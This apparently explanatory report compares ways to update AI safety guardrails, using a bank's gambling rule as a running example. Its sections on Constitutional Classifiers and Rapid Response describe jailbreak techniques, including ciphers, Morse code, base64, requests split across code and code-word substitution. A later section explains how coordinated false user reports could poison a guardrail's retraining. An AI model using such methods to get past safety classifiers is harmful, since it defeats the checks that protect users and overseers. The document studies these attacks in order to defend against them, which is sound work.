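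The model seems to have no successor, and OpenAI was still offering it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* adds ready-written policies on risks to teenagers, which operators can use with the model. Adapting one of these is easier than writing a policy from scratch, though none of them would cover a bank's own procedures.

### Guardrails that rely on the old policy

A guardrail may be given a new policy and still classify messages largely by the one it was trained on. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested this on five guardrails that receive the policy as part of their input, comparing each with the general-purpose model it was built from.

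One test used a widely adopted list of harms that guardrail makers often use for training. Another used 2,333 items about risks in financial services, such as misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a request broke the policy.

| Guardrail | Familiar policy | Financial policy | Its general-purpose model on the financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
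| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 73 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 84 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 85 | 83 | 86 |

On the financial policy, four of the five guardrails did worse than the general-purpose models they were trained from, as Llama Guard 4 had in the earlier trial with Bluesky's rules. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 55% of the violations, while its general-purpose model caught 83%. About 80% of what each model flagged was a real violation, so guardrail training had made Llama Guard 3 miss more violations under the new policy without making its flags more reliable.

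The guardrails performed worst on rules unlike those in their training. In a more detailed comparison, the models missed an average of 57% of violations of a rule on impartiality in financial services, but only 17% of violations involving personal data, which the familiar policy also covers. This is a problem for the bank, because the rules it has to write itself are usually missing from general policies.

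Liu and colleagues' remedy is Augmented Policy Training, which varies the policy during training so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising it. They made two kinds of change to an existing training set:

1. They removed between one and five categories at random from the policy shown with each example. Harmful examples always kept at least one category that they violated, so the classifier had to find the right one among those left.
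2. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the policy so that an example previously labelled safe now broke it, either by changing a definition or by adding a category. If the example was plainly harmless, they left it alone.

Suppose a training example asks which horse races are on this weekend. The example is safe under the original policy but violates the policy once a category for sports betting information is added. The classifier can tell this only by reading the new category.

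The method produced 48,192 training examples. These are the results for two small models:

| Model and training | F1, familiar policy | F1, financial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B), no guardrail training | 72 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), ordinary training | 87 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), Augmented Policy Training | 87 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), no guardrail training | 82 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), ordinary training | 87 | 75 |
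| Gemma 2 (2B), Augmented Policy Training | 87 | 80 |

The small Llama model applied the financial policy much better than the 8B version of Llama Guard. Gemma gained less. The method undid most of the damage from ordinary training, but Gemma applied the financial policy no better than it had before any guardrail training.

Naming the rule a request broke remained difficult. With the new training, the Llama model scored only 39 on that task under the financial policy, up from 2 with ordinary training. A bank that wants to send gambling requests and fraud requests to different teams shouldn't rely on such a model to sort them.

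Removing categories and rewriting them were both necessary. Removal alone raised the Llama model's score on the financial policy from 71 to 77, while rewriting alone made the model flag everything. Repeating the original examples until the training set was equally large lowered the score to 67, so the gain didn't come from having more data.

Liu and colleagues tested only English requests and small models, and they didn't study deliberate jailbreaks. They also didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, so their results don't show whether it has the same weakness. The bank can find out by giving its rule to both a guardrail and a general-purpose model and comparing their verdicts on the same messages.

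### The same image under opposite rules

An ordinary test can't always distinguish a classifier that applies the policy from one that just recognises risky content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an image test, PolicyShiftBench, that can. Its 2,000 cases use only 265 images, because each image appears under several policies. For 262 of the images, at least one policy requires blocking the image and another requires allowing it. For example, a picture of a naked body may be acceptable on a medical education site and forbidden on a family one.

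To get consistent labels, the researchers had three models describe what each image showed and used the majority answer. Fixed rules then turned those descriptions into verdicts. Each case had seven active rules, one for each kind of risk, and the correct verdict was to block the image if any of the seven rules blocked it.

The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, takes pairs in which the same image should get opposite verdicts. A pair counts only if the model gets both right. Suppose a test has 100 such pairs and a model blocks everything. It gets 100 of the 200 verdicts right and has an F1 score of 66.7, but its Policy Shift Score is zero. Some real models were close to that, as these averages show:

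| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 | 0.23 seconds |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.08 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.07 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 seconds |

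PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own model. They first trained it with the rules in random order, so that it couldn't rely on their position. They then trained it on pairs with the same image and opposite verdicts, and added a penalty for treating the two alike:

penalty = max(0, m − (b − a))

Here b is the model's score for blocking an image under the strict policy, a is its score for blocking the same image under the permissive policy, and m is the gap the researchers want between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the penalty is 0.7, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. Without this penalty, the model's average F1 dropped from 76.9 to 59.2, even though it still trained on the extra examples.

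Letting models write out their reasoning had mixed results. It raised the Policy Shift Score of one general-purpose Qwen model from 18.6 to 29.8, but also increased the time per image from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. When Song and colleagues trained their own model to reason before answering, it did worse than the version that gave only a verdict. OpenAI's reasoning classifier may still be the better choice for text, but the bank shouldn't assume that more reasoning always makes a model follow the rule more closely.

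Even PolicyShiftGuard was less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of policy, scoring 69.9%, compared with 86.3% on the kinds it had trained on. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% on the unfamiliar kinds. Human accuracy was 88% on the kinds PolicyShiftGuard had trained on and 90% on the others. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, found a similar weakness using five policies, ranging from one that allows every image in the test to one that forbids pictures of a kiss. Guardrails trained on a single policy did much worse under the others, and some also became worse at following instructions in general.

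These tests cover images, but the bank can apply the idea to messages. It could run 50 questions about lotteries through the classifier under two versions of the gambling rule, one that includes lotteries and one that leaves them out. Suppose the classifier gets 45 right under the first version and 40 under the second. Then it gets between 35 and 40 right under both. If that number were close to zero, the classifier's answers about lotteries would be coming from its training, and rewriting the rule would have little effect.

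### Learning from reported mistakes

An operator can store corrections for the guardrail to look up, instead of having somebody rewrite the rule after each mistake. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending data or operating other software. The same approach could work for an assistant.

The guardrail stays the same. At the end of each day, a language model turns the newly reported mistakes into a few general rules, such as "allow questions about blocking gambling payments". When a new request comes in, the system looks for stored rules with a similar meaning and adds them to the guardrail's input. If it finds no usable rules, the guardrail classifies the request without them.

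A handful of reports can easily produce a rule that is too broad. LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar cases in which some should have been allowed and others refused, and writes narrower rules that describe the difference. The bank's two kinds of question about payments getting past a block would probably form such a group.

Reports can also be wrong, so LiSA doesn't use a general rule until it has enough support. It estimates how often the rule is likely to be right, and takes a cautious figure that the true rate should exceed with 95% probability. If s reports support the rule and none contradict it, that figure is:

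confidence = 0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

A rule scores 0.22 with one supporting report, 0.549 with four and 0.607 with five. The default threshold is 0.55, so an uncontradicted rule needs five supporting reports before LiSA uses it. It needs about seven if one report contradicts it, and about 15 if five do. The narrow rules skip this test because their purpose is to flag to the guardrail that similar cases have had different verdicts.

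Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three sets of cases about privacy and harmful actions. In some runs they deliberately reversed a share of the reports. The table gives average F1 scores at the end:

| Method | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Looking up similar past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| General rules only | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
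| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

When the reports were correct, most of LiSA's lead came from the narrow rules, and without them it scored 93.1. The confidence test mattered more when reports were unreliable. With 20% of them wrong, LiSA scored 85.4 without the test.

The simulation makes the method look safer than it would be at the bank. In the simulation, the system received feedback on every mistake it made, but the bank's customers mostly report wrong refusals. Most of the bank's stored corrections would therefore be reasons to allow more, and the guardrail could gradually become too permissive. A group of users could also send the same false report five times, whereas the errors in the test were random.

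LiSA lets an operator set a higher threshold for rules that allow requests than for rules that refuse them. This would suit the bank, but Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this setting controls the balance between wrongly allowing requests and wrongly refusing them. The bank would do better to have staff review each rule that allows something new. It should also add the harmful answers it finds through its own monitoring.

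### Comparing requests with stored examples

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan's kNNGuard (July 2026) replaces the written rule with labelled examples. Mindgard, a security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, describes how it works in *kNNGuard* (2026).

1. The operator collects a small set of examples, normally 50 to allow and 50 to block.
2. An existing language model reads each one, and the system stores some of the numbers that the model computes internally along the way.
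3. When a new request arrives, the same model reads it, and the system finds the stored examples with the most similar numbers. Parts of the model that separate the two groups well count for more.
4. The system also compares the texts with an ordinary embedding model, gives more weight to whichever comparison is more confident, and allows or blocks the request.

The operator changes the boundary by adding or removing examples. The bank could add ten questions from customers whose block failed and ten from people trying to get around one. kNNGuard processed a set of 100 examples in 7.95 seconds. Mindgard compares this with nearly seven hours to retrain a classifier, but the retraining used 13,854 examples. kNNGuard took about seven minutes to process that many. Neither figure includes the time people need to write and label the examples.

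Across six subjects, kNNGuard had an average F1 score of 87.4 and took about 47 milliseconds per request. A classifier from NVIDIA scored 82.7 and took 126 milliseconds. kNNGuard did best at deciding whether a request was on-topic, scoring above 95 for programming and medicine. It did less well on safety, jailbreaks and attempts to smuggle in instructions. Over all six subjects, its false positive rate and miss rate added up to 26.3%. Mindgard tested its own method and cautions that not all the results are comparable.

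*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) later found that the method has a serious weakness with long messages. When inputs had more than 1,000 tokens and the stored examples had no more than 256, the comparison of internal numbers gave a harmful input a higher risk score than a harmless one between 51.3% and 59.8% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A customer's whole conversation can easily exceed 1,000 tokens, so the bank would need some long examples as well as short ones.

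The bank can't see the internal numbers of a model it rents, but it could run a small downloadable model just for this check. The bank would still need a written rule, because staff have to agree on how to label new examples and because a customer who complains deserves a better explanation than that her question resembled ten others.

### Adding a learned prefix

The last method changes the main model's behaviour instead of the guardrail's. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, call it safety policy patching. A patch is a sequence of 50 artificial tokens placed before every input. The tokens work somewhat like an instruction, but they are made of numbers found by training and don't correspond to words. A patch for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 adds roughly 200,000 parameters, an increase of 0.003%, so a supplier can send it to customers as a small file.

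To make a patch, the supplier needs another model that already behaves more safely. The supplier first trains the 50 tokens so that the old model imitates the safer one's answers. It then shows the old model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and adjusts the tokens to make the safer answer more likely. Arif and colleagues kept only pairs in which one answer was safe and the other was clearly less safe.

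They tested patches for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. On toxic language and gender bias, the patched models came close to the safer models they imitated. Telling the original model to write safe or unbiased responses helped very little. This suggests that a patch can achieve more than an extra instruction in the system prompt.

For the casino requests, a model to imitate is hard to find. A supplier may already have a less toxic model, but probably not one that refuses to name casinos while still explaining gambling blocks. Somebody would have to build that model first or write its answers by hand. The bank also can't install a patch in a model it rents, so it would have to ask the supplier to do it.

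### Choosing a method for the bank

The bank already has a written rule and only a few dozen real examples of each kind of request, so a classifier that reads the policy is the easiest place to start. If the slow checks become too expensive, staff can review the verdicts the bank has collected, and the bank can then use them as the examples for kNNGuard. The times in the table cover making the change but not testing it.

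| Method | Speed of a change | Cost | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard | Minutes, once the rule is written | High for each message, because the model reasons about it | A written rule and a few examples | Gets some verdicts wrong when it has to apply several policies at once |
| Editing the policy for a small classifier with Augmented Policy Training | Minutes, after the initial training | Low for each message, but somebody has to pay for the training | A written rule, plus about 48,000 examples for the initial training | Finds a violation but names the wrong rule |
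| Storing corrections with LiSA | Overnight, once enough reports have come in | Moderate, because the guardrail also has to read the stored rules | About five reports that agree for each general rule | Becomes too permissive if people report only wrong refusals |
| Changing the examples in kNNGuard | Seconds, once people have labelled the examples | Low for each message | About 100 labelled examples | Misjudges long messages if all the examples are short |
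| Installing a safety policy patch | Quick to install, but the supplier has to train it first | Very low for each message | A safer model to imitate and a set of prompts | Can't be made for a new rule if no model follows it yet |

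## Retraining the classifier on a new threat

Sometimes the bank's gambling rule is right but the classifier can't apply it. A user might ask for an illegal casino in classical Chinese, or hide the question in pieces of computer code. Adding a line to the policy won't help much if the classifier can't recognise the disguised request. Rewriting the policy has no effect on a classifier that doesn't take it as input, and a model that does may cost too much to run on every message. In these cases, the bank or its supplier has to train a classifier on examples of the new threat.

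Training takes thousands of examples, but the bank receives only about 40 requests for illegal gambling a month. Developers therefore have language models write most of the examples, based on either the written rules or a few real requests.

### How Anthropic turns rules into training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from written rules, called a constitution, that list kinds of content to block and kinds to permit. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals. Without a permitted list, the classifier would block too many legitimate requests.

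The researchers first tried giving instructions to a general model and asked outsiders to attack it. They switched to trained classifiers, which cost less to run and let them repair specific weaknesses. They build the training data as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals.
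2. Models vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or adding known jailbreaks.
3. A model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
4. The researchers add a large stock of harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.

They then train one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. The second gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new threat, they edit the constitution and generate new examples. The bank's gambling rule already has a block list and an allow list, so it could serve as a constitution with few changes.

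Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, for rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault, which retraining would not have fixed, let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

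The early version refused many more requests than later ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved version, trained on a constitution about chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This version raised the share of requests refused on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The same rise in the refusal rate at the bank would mean 76 more refusals among its 20,000 monthly requests.

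### The January 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the first version of the classifiers. An attacker could scatter a question across harmless-looking code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. The output classifier checked the answer without the request that explained the code words.

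These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but two of these attacks reduced its score to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two worried the researchers, because attackers could probably find others that lower the score less.

The new version has three main changes. One classifier now reads the answer together with the request. A check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to that classifier. This check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. For conversations the probe passes on, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

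Cunningham and colleagues measured each stage of the redesign. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, with the old design as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
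| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| The same, after a smaller classifier | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final version flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%. But the rebuilt old design refused only 0.073%, so the redesign itself may account for a drop of only about a third. The saving in computing is clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

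The security results are promising, but they are based on few discoveries. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design. One more discovery would have doubled the final version's rate.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed how the probe learns to judge unfinished answers. Suppose two answers begin with the same explanation of how a gambling block works. One then explains how to set one up, while the other lists casinos that get past it. Ordinary training applies the whole answer's label to every part of it, which pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%. The new method gives the most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless. It also averages scores over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd word from stopping an answer.

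The bank can't build a probe for a model it rents, but its broad gambling filter could do the first check, and a classifier that uses more compute could then check both sides of the conversation. The bank shouldn't expect a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, because few people ask Claude anything close to a question about nerve agents, while 1% of the bank's requests mention gambling and most of those are legitimate.

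### Learning from one example of an attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed starting from an observed attack instead of a rule. They argued that no defence would stop every jailbreak, so companies should get better at blocking new ones quickly.

Their method gives a language model one successful jailbreak. The model summarises how it works, then writes a similar one for a different harmful request. The researchers tried 1,000 times to generate variants for each technique and tested five ways of using the results. The best was to retrain the input classifier on the variants together with harmless requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

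They used six jailbreak techniques, and tested each on the version the classifier had learned from and on a version it had not seen. These are three of them:

| Technique | Version used for training | Unseen version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request in code | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |
| Hiding the request in a writing task | Completing a table or a program | Completing a paragraph |
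| Leading the conversation gradually to the subject | Ordinary text | Text in an encoding such as base64 |

After one example of each attack technique, the retrained classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% on the seen versions and 93.6% on the unseen ones, averaged over three main models. Training on many variants helped much more than repeating the original example. With repetition alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000 attempts at writing variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently.

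In another method, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to search for. These also worked well on seen versions but lost more of their effect on unseen ones. The bank could use such a pattern as a temporary fix while it trains a classifier.

Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection. They also warn that quick repair is a poor defence when a single answer can do great harm. Quick repair therefore suits the casino requests better than the staff-training jailbreak.

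In later work, Piet and colleagues tested weekly retraining, which can deal with gradual changes. Peng and colleagues' methods operated only on the input, but the attacks in Cunningham and colleagues' later study show that a guardrail also has to check answers.

If the bank trained a classifier on variants of its casino requests and on ordinary chatbot conversations, almost every example about gambling would be harmful, so the classifier could do well in training by blocking any mention of a casino. Sangfor's system addresses this by generating legitimate requests on the same subject.

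### One round of updates at Sangfor

Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor's system updates a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail. The gambling update began when staff confirmed that the guardrail was missing a new kind of harm. They spent about two hours describing the harm and its boundaries and collecting at least 30 examples, and the system did the rest.

Three language models wrote about 4,000 examples in about five hours. Half were harmful and half were benign, with equal numbers in Chinese and English. Using several models added variety and reduced the risk that one model's refusals would leave gaps. The harmful examples covered games from Texas hold'em to baccarat. The benign examples were all close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

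Another part of the system spent about three hours checking the format and labels of the examples. It looked for academic or anti-gambling text wrongly labelled harmful, and for betting advice presented as analysis and wrongly labelled benign. It sent faulty examples back for rewriting.

To choose which examples to keep, the system had the deployed guardrail judge each one eight times. It counted an example as hard if the guardrail got it wrong even once, or if the guardrail's average confidence was 80% or less. It kept every hard example. It also kept one easy example for every two hard ones on the side the guardrail handled better, and one for every four hard ones on the other side.

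For gambling, the system kept 2,740 examples, of which 2,080 were hard. Together with the rule above, those totals imply roughly this split:

| | Hard examples kept | Easy examples kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,520 | 380 | 1,900 |
| Benign | 560 | 280 | 840 |
| Total | 2,080 | 660 | 2,740 |

Most of the training examples are harmful requests because the old guardrail missed more than half of such requests. The easy examples keep the new guardrail from overcorrecting and from getting worse at what the old one did well.

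**Training and testing.** The system trained a new guardrail in about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors. It then used the F1 score to choose the next step:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90 | Generate new examples |
| F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Repair the guardrail with more training |

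A version that scored 97 on gambling but lost 6 points on role-play jailbreaks would therefore need repair. The repair stage rewards correct verdicts and penalises a missed harmful request more than a wrongly blocked one. It takes about eight more hours, and in the role-play round it raised F1 from 93.46 to 98.44. If the classifier fails on a threat a second time, staff take over.

The gambling update went out without repair. The results on Sangfor's gambling test set were:

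| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items detected | 42.58% | 98.88% |
| Harmful items missed | 205 | 4 |
| Benign items wrongly blocked | 17.79% (71 items) | 1.50% (6 items) |
| F1 | 52.42 | 98.61 |

The detection rate rose and the false positive rate fell, which changing the threshold alone couldn't have achieved. If the bank got the same rates, it would miss about one harmful gambling request every two months and wrongly block two or three legitimate ones a month.

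Ming and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the examples:

| Examples kept | Number | Harmful items detected | Benign items wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's selection | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% |
| All examples | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% |
| More easy examples on the weaker side | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% |

Using all the examples worked nearly as well as Sangfor's selection, and in the role-play round the two were practically equal. The selection mainly saves training time. A bank that trains a classifier only occasionally could keep all the examples, as long as the benign ones are close to the boundary.

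### How far to trust Sangfor's results

A full round took 16 hours, or 24 with repair, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats needed an update and the system closed 14 of them. Staff had previously managed three or four a month. These times are measured from when somebody finds the threat and exclude Sangfor's release review, so a customer would wait longer for protection.

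Two of the eight researchers work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. The test sets are the company's own, and its security team wrote some of the benign items. The same team decides what counts as harmful in the training examples, so a high score partly shows that the guardrail has learned Sangfor's definition of the harm, which another company might define differently.

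Some of the evidence is more independent. The researchers kept the 30 starting examples out of the test sets and published all the test sets. They also recreated three jailbreaks from other researchers' work, on which the final guardrail scored between 92.36 and 97.08. No outside test covered gambling or the other new subjects. The whole process also worked with three other base models, whose gambling scores rose from between 42.85 and 47.51 to above 98, so the result probably does not depend on one particular model, although the test items were the same.

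The system failed against only one threat, an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with relatively little text available for training. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor. After two failures, Sangfor passed the problem to its staff. A bank whose customers use such a language would need fluent speakers to write and check examples.

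The system also handles only a single request, with or without its answer, so the bank would have to add longer conversations to its training data to cover follow-up questions.

### Preventing the classifier from forgetting

Training on a new threat can make a classifier worse at detecting old ones. The same parameters influence its judgement on every subject, so changes that improve its verdicts on gambling may worsen those on loan fraud. If the bank trained its classifier only on gambling examples for a week, the training would no longer correct its mistakes on fraud.

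Sangfor addresses this by keeping the selected examples from every round and training a new guardrail from the original base model on all of them. This also makes a bad update easy to undo, because the company can return to the previous version and leave the bad examples out of the next one. The training set grows every round, however, so Sangfor selects which examples to keep.

The method has preserved earlier skills well so far:

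| Threat | F1 when first learned | F1 in the latest of the six versions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 98.44 | 97.87 |

The deployment rule would allow much larger losses. It compares each version only with the one before it, so a permitted loss of 5 points could occur again in the next round. Without breaking the rule, the gambling score could fall from 98.61 to 93.61 and then to 88.61, which is below the 90 points that Sangfor requires before it tries to repair a guardrail on a new threat. After five such rounds, the score would be 73.61. With 14 threats closed in two months, that could happen quickly.

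In practice, none of the five scores fell by more than 0.83 points in a single round. But the published rule counts only losses on earlier new threats, not on general safety tests. In the gambling round, the score on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set fell from 77.75 to 73.76, then recovered to 76.95 in the next. The bank could close both gaps by setting a minimum score for every threat and every general test, and comparing each new version with the best earlier result.

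*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a system with five small classifiers that each specialise in one area, such as cybersecurity or physical harm. A router model reads each conversation and selects which classifiers should check it. It can select several, or none if the conversation looks safe. To add a new area, the developer trains another classifier and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

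The researchers tested RouteGuard on conversations from nine earlier datasets, sorted into 15 kinds of harm. They kept two of the datasets out of training to see how well it handled unfamiliar sources. The table compares RouteGuard, using its largest router, with the best single classifier on each measure. The single classifiers had trained on all the areas together.

| Test | Best single classifier | RouteGuard |
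|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, familiar sources (accuracy) | 89.17% | 89.19% |
| Kind of harm, familiar sources (F1) | 71.84 | 72.21 |
| Safe or unsafe, unfamiliar sources (accuracy) | 84.77% | 87.09% |
| Kind of harm, unfamiliar sources (F1) | 46.38 | 53.00 |

The difference was tiny on familiar sources, but RouteGuard did better on unfamiliar ones, especially at naming the kind of harm, which would help a bank that sends fraud and gambling cases to different teams.

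Specialising helped some areas much more than others. The specialist for AI agents that act on a user's behalf scored 94.37, compared with 80.64 for a single classifier of the same size. The specialist for nonviolent misconduct scored slightly lower than the single classifier (81.53 against 82.58). Larger specialists brought little further improvement.

Mo and colleagues also added the five areas one at a time. Single classifiers trained on each new area in turn became worse at naming kinds of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of its earlier skill. The comparison didn't include Sangfor's method, which retrains one classifier on all the data at each step. The small differences on familiar sources suggest that this method would have performed well.

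RouteGuard still needs old data, because its router has to learn when to use the new specialist. The researchers retrained the router on a 20% sample from all areas, old and new. The router can also make mistakes that no specialist can correct. If it classifies a question about Sic Bo as needing no specialist, the system lets the question through, however good the gambling specialist is.

With only a few rules to maintain, the bank would probably do better to retrain one classifier on all the data. Specialist classifiers become more attractive when training on the full data takes too long or when different teams need to update their own areas.

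### Why a person confirms each new threat

Sangfor could save two hours a round by letting customer reports start an update automatically, but someone could then use false reports to teach the guardrail the wrong rule.

Suppose a group of users sends the bank 30 reports claiming that questions about gambling blocks help people evade the blocks. An automatic system might accept the claim and write a description of the supposed new harm. It would then turn the 30 reports into about 4,000 training examples, half of them labelled harmful.

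The later steps might not catch the mistake. The system takes its labelling rules from the same description, so it would approve the examples. The deployed guardrail correctly allows questions about gambling blocks, but each of those verdicts would now count as an error, so the system would classify the mislabelled examples as hard and keep them all. If the test set used the same false definition, the new guardrail would score well for blocking customers who want to stop gambling. Every later version would learn from the same examples until somebody removed them.

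An attacker could also try the opposite and report a harmful request as wrongly blocked. If the system accepted those reports, it would learn to allow such requests. Ming and colleagues don't report testing either kind of attack, so we don't know how well their human check would stop them.

At the bank, the person confirming a threat should read the original conversations instead of relying on the reports. They should check whether the reports come from unrelated customers, and whether the proposed rule would block anything the bank deliberately allows. They can resolve the false reports about gambling blocks by checking the allow list already in the bank's policy.

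## Testing, releasing and retiring rules

Before the bank starts using a new rule or a retrained classifier, it has to check that the change fixes the problem without causing a worse one. It has to do the same when a supplier sends a new version of a classifier.

### The release test

The test needs four sets of requests, none of which the classifier has seen in training:

- harmful requests about the new threat
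- harmful requests about every threat the guardrail already covers
- near-boundary benign examples for the new threat
- ordinary traffic, such as last month's requests

Suppose the bank retrains its classifier on gambling and gets these invented results:

| Test set | Requests | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with illegal gambling | 100 | Misses 58 | Misses 4 |
| Help with loan fraud | 100 | Misses 5 | Misses 6 |
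| Legitimate questions about gambling | 200 | Blocks 3 | Blocks 24 |
| Last month's legitimate requests on all subjects | 19,960 | Blocks 30 | Blocks 47 |

The new version raises the F1 score on the gambling items from 57.9 to 87.3, and the false positive rate on ordinary traffic rises only from 0.15% to 0.24%. But it blocks 12% of legitimate questions about gambling, up from 1.5%. The bank gets about 160 of these questions a month, so it would turn away about 19 of those customers instead of two. The classifier needs more benign examples before the bank releases it.

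One more miss on loan fraud could easily be due to chance. Staff should still read the requests that the two versions handled differently, because a single miss matters if it reveals a method that many people could copy.

Sangfor's deployment rule has no condition for ordinary traffic, so a version could pass while blocking more questions on unrelated subjects.

A company also needs to test for both kinds of error when it relaxes a rule. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to specify in detail which benign uses are exempt, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The company then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content and research that could be misused, while allowing more harmless requests.

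### Why a balanced test misleads

A balanced test contains equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, but in live traffic almost every request may be legitimate. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its guardrail catches 95 of the harmful ones. The table compares two false positive rates, taken from the refusal figures Anthropic reported for its earlier and later classifiers.

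| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught per day | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | About 3,800 | About 500 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 2.4% | 16% |
| F1 on live traffic | 4.8 | 27.3 |
| F1 on a balanced test | 97.2 | 97.4 |

The two guardrails score almost the same on the balanced test, although one blocks 3,300 more legitimate requests every day. The test has one legitimate request for each harmful one, so a false positive rate below 1% barely affects the score. Live traffic has 9,999 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

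A small test can't measure such low rates either. Among 400 legitimate requests, the first guardrail would block one or two on average and the second would usually block none, so the second could block more than the first by chance. Among the bank's 20,000 monthly requests, the first would block about 76 and the second about 10. The bank can therefore run a new version on last month's traffic and have staff read only the requests it blocks, since these include every false positive.

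Reading a random sample doesn't work for the miss rate. In the example, five harmful requests a day get through, about one in every 200,000 allowed requests, so a random sample would almost never include one. The bank needs a separate collection of harmful requests.

### Tests for wrongly blocked requests

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It is useful for finding models that refuse a prompt because of a single word, but the prompts may be in newer models' training data.

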